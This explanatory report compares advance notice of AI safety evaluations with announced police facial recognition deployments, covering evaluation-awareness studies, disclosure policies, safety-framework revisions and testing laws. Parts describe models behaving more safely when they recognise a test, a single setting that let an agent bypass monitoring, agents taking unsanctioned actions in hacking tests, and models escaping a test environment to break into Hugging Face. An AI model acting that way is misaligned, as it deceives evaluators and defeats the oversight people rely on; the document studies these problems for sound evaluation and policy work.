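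These results may understate the effect of recognition, because internal signs of awareness remained fairly common in the blackmail scenario even after steering. They may also overstate how much recognition matters in ordinary use. Reasoning about whether it is being tested may be part of how a model detects suspicious requests, in which case the same reasoning would occur when the request came from a real criminal.

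Other experiments have also found that awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how steering Sonnet 4.5 away from some internal features linked to fake or suspicious content reduced its remarks about testing and increased its misaligned behaviour. Bharadwaj summarises work by AISI and the interpretability company Goodfire, which found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates their safety scores. Heidari and colleagues report that, in the same work, awareness caused Kimi K2.5 to refuse more requests on the safety benchmark FORTRESS. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which reasoning about being evaluated made models less likely to take covert actions.

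Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*. They compared responses in which open-weight models did and did not mention a test. They also inserted or removed sentences about being tested partway through the models' reasoning, as Jonnalagadda (2026) describes. Neither approach showed much effect on the models' behaviour. Kaplan (2026) offers some indirect support in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on harmful advice and measured how far their conduct shifted. The questions that looked most like tests showed as much of a shift as the others, though Kaplan could not rule out that looking like a test had some influence.

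The results may disagree partly because the teams changed different things. Knecht and colleagues edited what the models wrote, which may not stop the models from recognizing a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use type hints, a kind of label in Python code, more often in test-like settings. When they resampled one model's reasoning until no detectable remark about testing remained, it still used the labels 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller replication with another model, the gap was 65 points. Because the researchers trained the models to have this habit, the experiment shows that such a habit can persist without the remarks but doesn't measure how often models develop one.

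The direction of the effect may also depend on the purpose a model attributes to the test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with requests from FORTRESS when its reasoning treated them as a test of its ability rather than of its boundaries. Large effects in opposite directions could largely cancel out in an average over both cases.

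The experiments suggest that recognising a test leads some models to give safer-looking answers to harmful requests. Researchers have found little or no effect in other models and on other kinds of test, so evaluators can't correct scores for test awareness by subtracting a standard amount.

### How much of this comes from advance notice

Most of the cues that researchers have identified are in the test itself, so a model would still encounter them if the evaluator announced nothing. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that models' recognition of tests depended on how plausible the task was, and that removing certain instructions about the model's own thinking eliminated this recognition even in capable models. The BrowseComp question that led Opus 4.6 to infer that it might be a test was too specific to sound like a real request.

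Public descriptions of tests could add to these cues. Models are trained on research papers, system cards and blog posts, many of which explain how safety tests work. To measure the effect, researchers can train one copy of a model on such descriptions and compare it with a copy that was not trained on them. In one experiment of this kind, by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026, cited by Heidari and colleagues), fine-tuning models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed made them score as safer on safety benchmarks, although the models never mentioned being tested.

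This is the most direct evidence that publishing a method can affect a later test, but it is weak. Fine-tuning concentrates a model's training on documents about one subject, whereas a real announcement would be a few pages among billions. The documents also described evaluation design, which is much more informative than a notice that an institute will test a model in March. None of the experiments described here compares a model exposed to a real announcement with an otherwise identical model that wasn't.

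Timing also limits the effect. Anthropic's public web data for Opus 4.6 ended in May 2025, and Apollo tested the model in January 2026. An announcement from Apollo in the autumn would have come too late for that data, but it could still have reached the model through later training or a web search during the test. *LiveBrowseComp* notes that major news can enter a model within days through training updates, but few evaluation notices are major news. A late announcement is therefore more likely to reach the next generation of models, which matters if the evaluator plans to reuse the test.

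### Why a date or a promise to publish reveals little

To behave differently in a test, a model has to be able to tell which of its conversations are tests, and the date helps little with that. Suppose an institute announces that it will run 1,000 test conversations with a public model in a particular week, and the model has 70 million conversations that week. A model that knew the date would still have to pick out one test conversation in every 70,000.

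If a model knows which week of the year it will be tested, the odds that a conversation in that week is a test are 52 times higher than if the tests could fall in any week. A phrase that appears in half of the test prompts, but in only one ordinary conversation in 10,000, raises the odds by a factor of 5,000. Evaluators who worry that a model will recognize their tests should therefore put more effort into the wording of the prompts than into hiding the date. The date matters even less before a model's release, because every conversation that an outside evaluator starts with it is a test. Developers can make more use of a date, since they can prepare a version of the model for it.

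A promise to publish the results doesn't identify the test conversations either, and it doesn't reveal which answers the evaluator wants. At most, it could give a model that has already recognised the test another reason to care about the outcome. The studies above didn't test the effect of announcing only a date or a promise to publish, so this conclusion rests on reasoning about what a model could do with the information. A model can learn more from details of the method, because they describe features it can look for in a prompt.

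## Advance notice of police facial recognition

British police forces often publish the date and place before they use live facial recognition (LFR), in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. People who dislike being scanned can then take another route, but so can people the police are looking for. An announced test date is less useful to an AI model, because it gives little indication of which of the model's conversations are tests.

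### From the watchlist to a police stop

The High Court's April 2026 judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* describes how the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, uses facial recognition.

1. Officers put pictures of the people they are looking for on a watchlist for that deployment. These may be suspects, people wanted by the courts or missing people. The software turns each face into a set of numbers.
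2. Officers set up the cameras, usually on a van. The area in which a camera can capture a usable face is called the zone of recognition.
3. The software turns the face of everyone who enters the zone into numbers too, and gives each a score for its similarity to the faces on the watchlist.
4. If a score exceeds a threshold, which the Met has set at 0.64 since July 2024, the system alerts the officers. Otherwise it deletes the numbers immediately and blurs the face on the video feed.
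5. A trained officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. Under the Met's policy, an alert alone is not enough to justify an arrest.

From January to early September 2024, the Met's system produced one false alert for every 33,435 faces scanned. In February, it wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, to his brother, who was wanted for breach of bail. Officers stopped Thompson near London Bridge, and he showed them a photo of his passport to identify himself. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, later challenged the Met's policy in the High Court.

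### What forces publish beforehand

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, advises forces in its guidance page *Where* (2022) to announce a facial recognition deployment on their website and social media, then put up signs outside the zone of recognition. The signs should give people enough time to exercise "their right not to walk into the zone".

The College makes an exception for critical threats that leave no time for an announcement. It also wants forces to give notice "without undermining the objectives of the deployment", which leaves them some freedom to withhold details that would help a suspect. It sets no minimum period of notice.

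The Met's policy allows deployments without advance notice if they are urgent, or if they are based on specific intelligence (for example, that a particular suspect will be at a particular station) and an announcement could expose the source or defeat the purpose. Officers must still put up signs on the day. The policy does not apply to covert operations.

Three forces' announcements in 2026 show how much the detail varies:

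- The Metropolitan Police publishes its policy, its legal justification, and assessments of the effects on data protection and equality. These documents cover its use of the technology in general. Under the policy, the public should also hear about each deployment in advance.
- Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page listed nine deployments between 14 October and 19 November. Each entry gave a town or city centre and a date, with no time, street or purpose.
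- On 5 November, Avon and Somerset Police (2026) announced that its first deployment was planned for Bath on 25 November. It promised to publish the hours and the exact area beforehand. It also described its general aims and said that the elected police commissioner had consulted residents and academics about oversight.

A general assessment may reveal little about the effects on a particular neighbourhood. In *Met Police challenged on claim LFR supported by ‘majority of Lewisham residents’*, Computer Weekly reports that it obtained the Met's community impact assessment for the London borough of Lewisham, which showed minimal direct consultation with residents. It also reports that councillors there learned of a March 2024 deployment only two weeks beforehand.

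### Bridges and the legal case for publishing rules

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, brought the case that established what British police must publish. South Wales Police had scanned crowds in a shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. The force normally announced deployments on Facebook and Twitter, displayed large notices about 100 metres from the cameras, and handed out cards. Bridges said he had come within ten feet of the van in the shopping street without seeing a sign. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal thought it reasonable to suppose that many of the people scanned did not know they were being scanned.

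The court ruled that the force had acted unlawfully because its rules gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, not because of poor publicity. Human rights law requires any interference with private life to follow rules that are clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. A force can meet that requirement by publishing its criteria for choosing people and places, without necessarily publishing the date of each deployment.

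The High Court applied the same test to the Met's newer policy and upheld it. The policy allows three uses: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect an event or important infrastructure, and to find someone on the basis of specific intelligence. It limits the watchlist and the location for each use. A crime hotspot, for instance, must be in the top quarter of small areas in its police district for crime or for how fast crime is rising.

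The judges also cited a 1984 European ruling on telephone tapping. Under that ruling, people must be able to find out when the law allows the state to tap a phone, but they have no right to know when the state is likely to tap theirs, since they could then change their conduct. Facial recognition with signs on the street is less secretive than phone tapping, but the ruling shows how public rules can constrain the police without warning a suspect. Local Government Lawyer reported in *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras* that an appeal against the High Court's judgment was planned.

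### Avoidance and scrutiny by the public

Someone who wants to avoid being scanned on the way to work needs to know where and when police will use the cameras, not just the rules for using them, and needs another route. If the cameras face the only entrance to a station, commuters who see a sign still have little choice.

Notice can also deter people from doing things they have a right to do. If police announce cameras at a demonstration, some people may stay at home. The Met's policy requires senior officers to consider this effect before they approve a deployment, and to treat sites such as clinics, places of worship and polling stations as sensitive.

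Advance notice of a new programme gives opponents time to organise. In August 2026 eight campaign groups wrote to Nottinghamshire Police about its proposed roll-out and asked for an immediate halt (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt*). Notice of individual dates lets observers watch officers at work, but it leaves other questions unanswered. Garbett, a London Assembly member who wants the Met to stop using the technology, complained in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026) that the Met had not published the true cost of its deployments, so nobody could judge whether they achieved more than other policing would.

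### Were the London trials research or policing?

The Met tested facial recognition on the public ten times between 2016 and 2019, and announced at least some of these trials in advance. HSToday reported that before the trial on 17 and 18 December 2018, the Met named the locations as Soho, Piccadilly Circus and Leicester Square, and promised leaflets and posters.

Two University of Essex researchers, Fussey and Murray (2019), observed the last six trials. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* concluded that the Met had mixed research with ordinary policing. The Met's evaluation concentrated on technical accuracy, and the researchers found no clear plan for learning whether the cameras were useful to the police, although this was one of the stated aims. A plan like those medical researchers register would have specified a measure of usefulness before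 the trials began.

It was also unclear whether the Met had considered methods that affected fewer people. Police in Berlin had used a watchlist of volunteers, and US government evaluators had tested systems on crowds without sending officers to stop anyone. Members of the Met's team replied that a volunteers-only trial in April 2019 had taught them little about real operations. This supports testing in public eventually, but London's police ethics panel objected that the Met had not shown it had exhausted simulations first.

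The confusion affected passers-by as well. In research, someone who avoids the cameras is declining to take part, but a police officer may treat avoiding them as suspicious. In Romford in January 2019, officers stopped a man who had covered his face, and fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour after an argument. Notice gives people a real choice only if they can avoid the cameras without being penalised.

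The best times for research also differed from the best times for policing. Police briefings for Soho showed that serious violence was concentrated at weekends between 11 pm and 4 am. The cameras ran on a Monday and a Tuesday, from about 8 am to 4 pm. Evaluators wanted to test them in daylight, and the Met was short of officers at night.

Fussey and Murray analysed 42 matches from the six trials. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to stop the people in the other 26, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, the system had correctly identified eight and misidentified 14. Some reports called the system 81% inaccurate, but that figure counts the four people lost in the crowd as errors. The journalist Thompson (2019) reports in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the Met declined to comment on a draft of the review, then attacked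 the findings when they were published.

### Whether wanted people stay away

Officers at the London trials believed that publicity was reducing the number of matches. At the second trial in Stratford, east London, several blamed it for the very low number, and one said that by the afternoon the whole neighbourhood knew about the trial.

This is weak evidence of avoidance, because the officers could see only who came. The cameras were in the Westfield shopping centre, while the crime that had prompted the deployment was concentrated some distance away, beyond several railway lines and a main road, so there might have been few matches even if nobody had heard about the trial. The officer was also describing news that spread during the day, which could have happened even if the police had announced nothing in advance but had parked a marked van beside a sign.

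The extra effect of advance notice therefore depends on wanted people who hear about a deployment before they set out. Some of them could easily stay away. A man with an outstanding warrant who learns that cameras will be in Bolton on Tuesday can shop on Wednesday, just as some truckers take inspection week off. But he may not read police websites or know that he is on a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police, in *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, reported more than 2,000 arrests using the technology since the start of 2024. The Met announces most deployments, so many wanted people evidently come anyway, but nobody knows how many others stay away.

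Whether the police lose anything when someone stays away depends on what that person does instead. If a robber avoids the high street and robs nobody that day, the cameras have deterred a crime. If he robs someone in the next town, they have displaced it. If he was only going shopping, the police have missed an arrest and crime is unchanged. Each case appears in the deployment figures as one fewer match.

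Officers at the first Stratford trial that Fussey and Murray observed claimed its benefits included deterring and displacing crime, but offered no evidence. Local officers gave the researchers credible accounts of a deterrent effect on one day, but other factors could have kept crime down that day. Uniformed officers can deter crime on their own, so a fair test of the cameras would compare them with an equally visible patrol without cameras. It would also count crimes in the surrounding streets to detect displacement.

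### Croydon and Norwich

The Met's recent pilot in Croydon, south London, produced much larger numbers than the early trials. Officers ran 24 operations between October 2025 and March 2026, using cameras fixed to street furniture at two points on the high street. More than 470,000 people walked past, and police made 173 arrests, with one false alert. That is about seven arrests per operation, or one for every 2,700 passers-by.

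In Norwich, by contrast, police scanned more than 7,000 faces without a match. At Croydon's rate, scanning 7,000 faces would lead to two or three arrests on average, and about 8% of such deployments would lead to none by chance. Wanted people might have stayed away, but there are many other possible explanations, such as a shorter watchlist, fewer wanted people in the city or chance.

Neither place had an unannounced deployment to compare with the announced ones, so the figures cannot show whether notice reduced the number of matches or, in Croydon, the number of arrests. The Met also reported that crime fell during the pilot, but its announcement did not include the size of the fall or the trend in similar areas without cameras.

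The Croydon records could still help show whether wanted people avoid the cameras. Officers returned to the same two places for six months, so if wanted people learned to stay away, the number of matches per 10,000 faces should have fallen. A steady rate would count against the idea that word of the cameras drives most wanted people away. A fall would not prove avoidance, because arrests also take wanted people off the streets and the watchlist changes with each deployment.

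A better test would be an experiment in which a force planned 40 similar operations and chose 20 at random to announce a week ahead. It would put up signs at all 40, so that only the advance notice differed between the groups. At Croydon's arrest rate, each group would produce about 144 arrests if notice had no effect. That would probably be enough to detect a 30% fall in arrests in the announced group, but not a 10% fall. Day-to-day differences between operations would make the test less sensitive.

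The unannounced half would conflict with the Met's current policy, which allows secrecy only in exceptional circumstances. The force could instead compare two weeks' notice with one day's notice. That would show whether longer notice leads to fewer arrests, while still giving the public some warning every time.

### Fixed cameras and the planned law

The Met plans to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, and to speed up the roll-out across the rest of London from 2027. It calls them static rather than permanent because it intends to move them as crime patterns change. In Croydon it switched the cameras on only during operations, with officers nearby, so whether passers-by were scanned still depended on the date. But people can easily overlook a camera on a lamppost, and those who notice it cannot tell from the camera alone whether it is scanning.

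The date of an operation matters less as operations become more frequent. A shopper or a suspect who knows the dates can avoid Oxford Street two days a month, but not every day. A force that runs its cameras daily therefore has less reason to hide the dates, and residents would learn more from a map of the cameras, the rules for the watchlist and regular figures on alerts, errors and arrests than from the dates.

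The High Court declined to consider the legal implications of permanent cameras, calling the question speculative. Parliament may have to settle it. Police now rely on their general common-law powers, together with data protection law, human rights law and their own policies. The government opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025. In June 2026, with no such law in force, Big Brother Watch urged the Met to halt its deployments until Parliament had legislated, SC Media reported in *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

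### American laws on surveillance technology

Some American cities require notice before the police buy or first use a surveillance technology. In Oakland, California, the police must publish a proposed policy and an assessment of the technology's effects, and the city council must approve the technology at a public meeting. Residents can object before the city spends any money.

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a draft policy at least 90 days before they use a new technology. The public has 45 days to comment, and the police commissioner must consider the comments before issuing a final version. The act does not require approval or give the city council a veto.

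Laws that require advance notice reveal little that a particular suspect could use. Someone who reads that the police intend to buy facial recognition cameras still does not know where the cameras will be on a given day. The main drawback for the police is delay. In March 2024 San Francisco's voters approved a measure that lets officers use many new technologies for up to a year before they must submit a policy for approval. A trial could therefore end before the public had any say in it.

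The New Orleans police avoided public notice by relying on a private group's cameras. A 2022 city ordinance allowed facial recognition in searches for specific suspects in violent crimes and required reports to the city council. In May 2025 the *Washington Post* revealed that officers had been receiving live alerts on their phones for about two years from Project NOLA, a private non-profit with more than 200 facial recognition cameras. The alerts had contributed to dozens of arrests, which the department did not include in its reports to the council. The police superintendent had paused the alerts in April, while the newspaper was investigating.

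New Orleans was in effect an unannounced deployment, but it cannot serve as the comparison that Croydon and Norwich lack. An arrest rate cannot be calculated without a count of faces scanned, and the cameras ran continuously in a different country with different watchlists. The case does show that a notice law needs to cover alerts from private cameras as well as police-owned equipment.

### How far the comparison with AI evaluation holds

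The public can hold police and AI evaluators to published rules without knowing every detail of the next deployment or test. The Met can publish its criteria for watchlists and locations without announcing an intelligence-led operation in advance. Similarly, an AI institute can publish what counts as a failure but keep its test questions private.

The comparison with AI evaluations is weaker on the question of who adapts to advance notice. The developer or the model itself can adapt to an AI evaluation, whereas the facial recognition software tested in a police trial works the same way whether or not police announce the date. A suspect might adapt, but notice is mainly meant to protect the thousands of other people who walk past.

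Announcing a police trial therefore distorts some measurements much more than others. False alerts come from people who are not on the watchlist, most of whom will pass the cameras anyway, so an announced trial can measure the false-alert rate fairly well. Evaluators can also measure how often the software misses someone by adding volunteers to the watchlist and sending them past the cameras, as the Met did on a small scale in its early trials. Notice mainly risks distorting the count of wanted people found, the figure police forces use to show that the technology works.

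A police force may also be content if suspects stay away. Under the Met's policy, officers protecting a large event can legitimately aim to deter people who threaten public safety, so a carnival with no matches and no violence could count as a success. An AI evaluator gains no comparable benefit from a model that behaves well only during the test.

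## What is disclosed about tests before a model is released

Users usually learn which tests a new AI model went through only on the day of its release, whereas passers-by can read about a facial recognition trial on a street sign before they walk into it. Developers do publish some general information earlier, mainly the abilities they would consider dangerous and the safeguards they would then add, but they write these commitments themselves and can change them.

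### Who knows what during one evaluation

A developer's safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and describes what the developer will do when a model reaches one. The table starts with the framework, then shows the invented institute from earlier testing a model's hacking ability before release.

| Stage | Developer | Institute | Public |
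|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, months or years earlier | Knows the thresholds and its own tests | Knows the thresholds | Knows the thresholds |
| Access agreement, eight weeks before release | Learns the dates, the general method and the failing result | Learns that the model exists and what access it will get | Knows at most that the two sides have a standing agreement |
| Two-week test | May be able to see the prompts | Knows the tasks and sees the scores | Learns nothing |
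| Feedback | Learns the findings, including weaknesses to repair | Knows what it found, but not everything the developer will change | Learns nothing |
| System card, on release day | Decides what to include | Can check how the card describes its test | Learns that the test took place, usually with a summary |
| Institute's own report, if there is one | Can compare it with the card | Decides what to withhold | Learns more about the method and its limits |

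Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an API. The evaluator's software sends prompts to a model running on the developer's computers, so the developer may be able to see them. An evaluator can easily hide its tasks from everyone else, but to hide them from the developer it needs an agreement that the developer won't read or store them.

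After a developer publishes its framework, the public learns nothing more about the tests until the system card comes out, although the developer decides whether to release the model during that time. An outside expert who finds a flaw in a test after release can help improve the next test, but people are already using the model by then.

### A published threshold is a form of notice

A developer that publishes a threshold discloses what would count as a failure, often long before anyone has built the model. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

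Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. One advantage is that a developer can't train a model to do badly on a test that nobody has named. But it also leaves Anthropic free to decide which scores matter after seeing them.

Another threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if, among other conditions, the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate. Suppose developers' computing power and the efficiency with which they use it each normally triple every year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

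Anthropic can declare this threshold met without any model having failed a test, because expectations count. It did so on 10 November 2026, in a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its newest model's system card that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because only the filing took future models into account.

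### Commitments that Anthropic changed

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy, along with the old versions. Changes since 2024 include the following:

| Date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six | To avoid rushed tests, after the latest round finished three days late |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its "ASL-3" security standard must stop | Described as a minor revision |
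| February 2026 | Dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place | Unclear thresholds, slow government action, and measures that one company could not achieve alone |
| April 2026 | Specified that "double" refers to progress in AI, not to researchers' productivity | Readers had pointed out that the wording was unclear |
| May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat of concern more closely |

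The February change was the largest. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy required Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

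Anthropic also said that government action had been slow and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive put the argument about competitors more bluntly to *TIME*, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In April the company added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate, a much weaker statement than a promise to pause.

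### How this compares with switching outcomes in a trial

Anthropic changed its policy after learning how its models performed, much as researchers might switch a trial's primary outcome after seeing the data, and it had an interest in the result. The May 2025 amendment looks most like a switched outcome, because it narrowed a security requirement in the same month that Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 safeguards.

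The main difference from clinical trials is disclosure. Anthropic dates its changes and usually explains them, whereas auditors of clinical trials mostly complained about changes that the papers did not declare. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including updated thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons. Anthropic also archives former safety goals in their original wording in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. One goal from February 2026 was to match all the participants in its bug bounty, which rewards people for finding ways round its safeguards. Anthropic recorded this goal as completed in October, almost three months early, but it assessed the result itself.

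A safety framework also has to cover models that nobody has built yet, so it will need more revision than the plan for a single trial. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should judge each revision on its merits. If people treat every change as a betrayal, companies will hesitate to admit mistakes and will promise less in the first place.

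Critics reply that the original commitment made no exception for competitors' actions. One commenter in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong wrote that employees had talked about revising the policy as they learned more, but never about making it conditional on other companies doing the same. Another critic, thezvi, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that abandoning the commitment openly was more honest than changing it quietly just before a release.

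Both sides have a point, and readers can use the log to apply either standard. Anyone can ask whether the 2023 commitment would have delayed a model that Anthropic released in 2026. But people who relied on the commitment in 2023 got less than they had been led to expect. A company could make later changes less suspicious by applying each new threshold only to models it has not yet tested, much as researchers can register a study for the next language model to come out.

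### The UK institute's case for confidentiality

In February 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said it would keep the details of its methodology confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed" (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It would publish a selection of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information. The institute also stressed that it was not a regulator, did not certify any system as safe and was not responsible for developers' release decisions.

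The fear of manipulation is reasonable, because evidence on contamination and evaluation awareness suggests that developers and models can use test items and details about how a test works. The institute also reuses some of its tests, so the developer of the next model can learn about them in advance from a report on an earlier one. An evaluator that planned to use each task only once could publish much more.

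The institute now discloses a good deal about its tests after they end, but it keeps its plans for individual evaluations internal. Its 2026 reports describe the test conditions and give the number of successes and failures. eWeek reports that the institute also disclosed the unsanctioned actions agents took during its July hacking tests, 17 involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

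The public can therefore still learn about the institute's tests under the confidentiality policy, but the institute decides what to disclose and when. If a result is missing, readers cannot tell whether the institute never ran the test, is still working on the report or has decided to withhold it. Publishing a bare list of completed evaluations would help, and developers would learn very little about the tasks from it.

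### What the Canadian guidance would publish

Canada's ISED advises evaluators to be as transparent as possible by default and to decide deliberately what to withhold. Evaluators should explain the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflict of interest. Other researchers can then find mistakes, and a hospital or government department can judge whether a result applies to its own use of the model.

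The guidance names three kinds of material that evaluators may need to hold back:

- Dangerous content, such as questions and answers about making a biological weapon. Instead of the dataset, the evaluator can describe how it built and checked the questions, and perhaps add harmless invented examples.
- Successful methods of attack. The evaluator can send these securely to the developer or a trusted government body, and give the public only a general description.
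- Test items that could contaminate later models. ISED advises evaluators to keep a large share of these private, since developers can use even a published sample to generate similar training data.

Most of this advice concerns what to report after a test, and it does not ask evaluators to publish dates or tasks in advance. It conflicts with the UK institute's policy mainly over disclosing the test method. ISED wants evaluators to describe the method clearly unless there is a specific danger, whereas the UK statement generally treats its details as confidential.

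### Commercial secrets and short testing periods

Developers have their own reasons for secrecy. Outside evaluators learn that an unreleased model exists, and they may also see valuable training methods. An access agreement can protect this information by letting the developer remove some of it from the final report. Charnock and colleagues recommend defining that right narrowly, so that a developer can redact a security detail but not a finding that merely makes it look bad. The evaluator should also say whether a redaction affects its conclusions.

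Charnock and colleagues describe a compromise for developers that are reluctant to let evaluators publish their findings. The agreement can include an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings, but the evaluator would still disclose the purpose and dates of its work. This would serve part of the purpose of medical trial registers, which let outsiders count the studies with no posted results. However, Charnock and colleagues warn that readers could mistake the fact that a review took place for evidence that the developer's practices are adequate.

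Time is often the tightest constraint, as it was for AISI and Apollo with Claude Opus 4.6. AISI had three working days, which is too short to consult the public about a test plan. An evaluator that wants comments on its method has to ask for them between releases, before it knows which model it will test next. Asking then also makes it harder for a developer to insist on changes that suit a particular model.

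### When evaluators work inside the company

Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer's offices with access similar to its employees'. They can examine how the company uses its most capable models internally, which a test through an API would largely miss. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents.

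The proposal distinguishes five arrangements for timing:

| Timing | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| At the developer's discretion | Easy to arrange, so useful for trying out new kinds of review | The developer may invite evaluators only when it expects good news |
| Periodic, for example every three months | Evaluators can compare results and check repairs | The developer can prepare documents and staff |
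| Event-based, after an incident or a large gain in ability | Evaluators look when the risk has changed | They depend on the developer to report the event |
| Unannounced, at the evaluator's discretion | Evaluators are more likely to see normal working conditions | Costly and hard to arrange |
| Continuous | No gaps between reviews | Needs the most staff, and evaluators may grow too close to the company |

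In an unannounced assessment, the developer would know that evaluators might come within an agreed period, but not on which day. Charnock and colleagues give three reasons for such visits. Evaluators would be less likely to see records and behaviour prepared for them. They could check whether the findings of a scheduled review still held. And the possibility of a visit might encourage good practice all year.

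However, a developer needs time to vet visiting evaluators, give them secure laptops and arrange supervision. A surprise visit may also force it to make staff available at short notice or even pause a large training run. The assessments are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes surprises can refuse them. Surprise also adds little if the developer can't easily alter what the evaluators came to examine.

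Some of these difficulties arise mainly on the first visit. A developer could vet evaluators and set up their laptops months beforehand, then let them choose the day. As with the restaurant inspections, how much surprise helps depends on what the evaluators want to see. Employees can move an awkward discussion to a private channel within minutes of hearing about a visit, but they can't hide a software fault that they don't know about. Anthropic had agreed to METR's assessment in advance, and METR still found that changing one setting was enough to make an agent's activity bypass the monitoring.

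Announcing how long an assessment will last can also cause problems. In July and August 2026, METR and the research organisation Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators planned two days at OpenAI's offices but needed six. Even then, they could not question the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A fixed end date would have given them less time to follow up unexpected findings.

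Charnock and colleagues conclude that assessments should be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. American regulators already place permanent inspectors at nuclear power plants and very large banks. With permanent inspectors, there is no single inspection day to prepare for, though employees may still speak more carefully when an evaluator is in the room. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators and proposes that the law require them.

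### What laws and agreements require

By late 2026, several governments had rules or voluntary arrangements for testing the most capable models:

| Rule or agreement | Status | Main provisions on testing and disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to developers that sign it | A safety framework and evaluations by qualified independent evaluators |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Enacted | A published safety framework |
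| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties begin a year later | A published framework, disclosure of risk assessments and an annual independent audit |
| US federal testing | Voluntary | Early access to models for government evaluators |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Signed by six companies; not binding | Safety commitments, including external auditors |
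| UK testing | Voluntary | Access for AISI before release, by agreement |

None of these requires a developer to tell the public about a particular test in advance, according to descriptions by lawyers, researchers and journalists. A safety framework gives only general notice. Under the Illinois law, for example, large developers will have to describe their approach to using outside evaluators, but not name the evaluator, the date or the test.

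The Illinois law requires more disclosure of results. Large developers must disclose summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. This does not require them to report every test. A developer could omit a poor score on an ordinary coding benchmark, and its risk assessment summary need not include how many prompts the team tried.

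An auditor might notice what a developer's summary of its tests leaves out. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the annual audit as the main step beyond the laws in California and New York. Developers will have to publish redacted audit reports, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. But the auditor's job is to check compliance with the law, which may not include listing unpublished tests. The audit duty begins only in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small for the largest developers.

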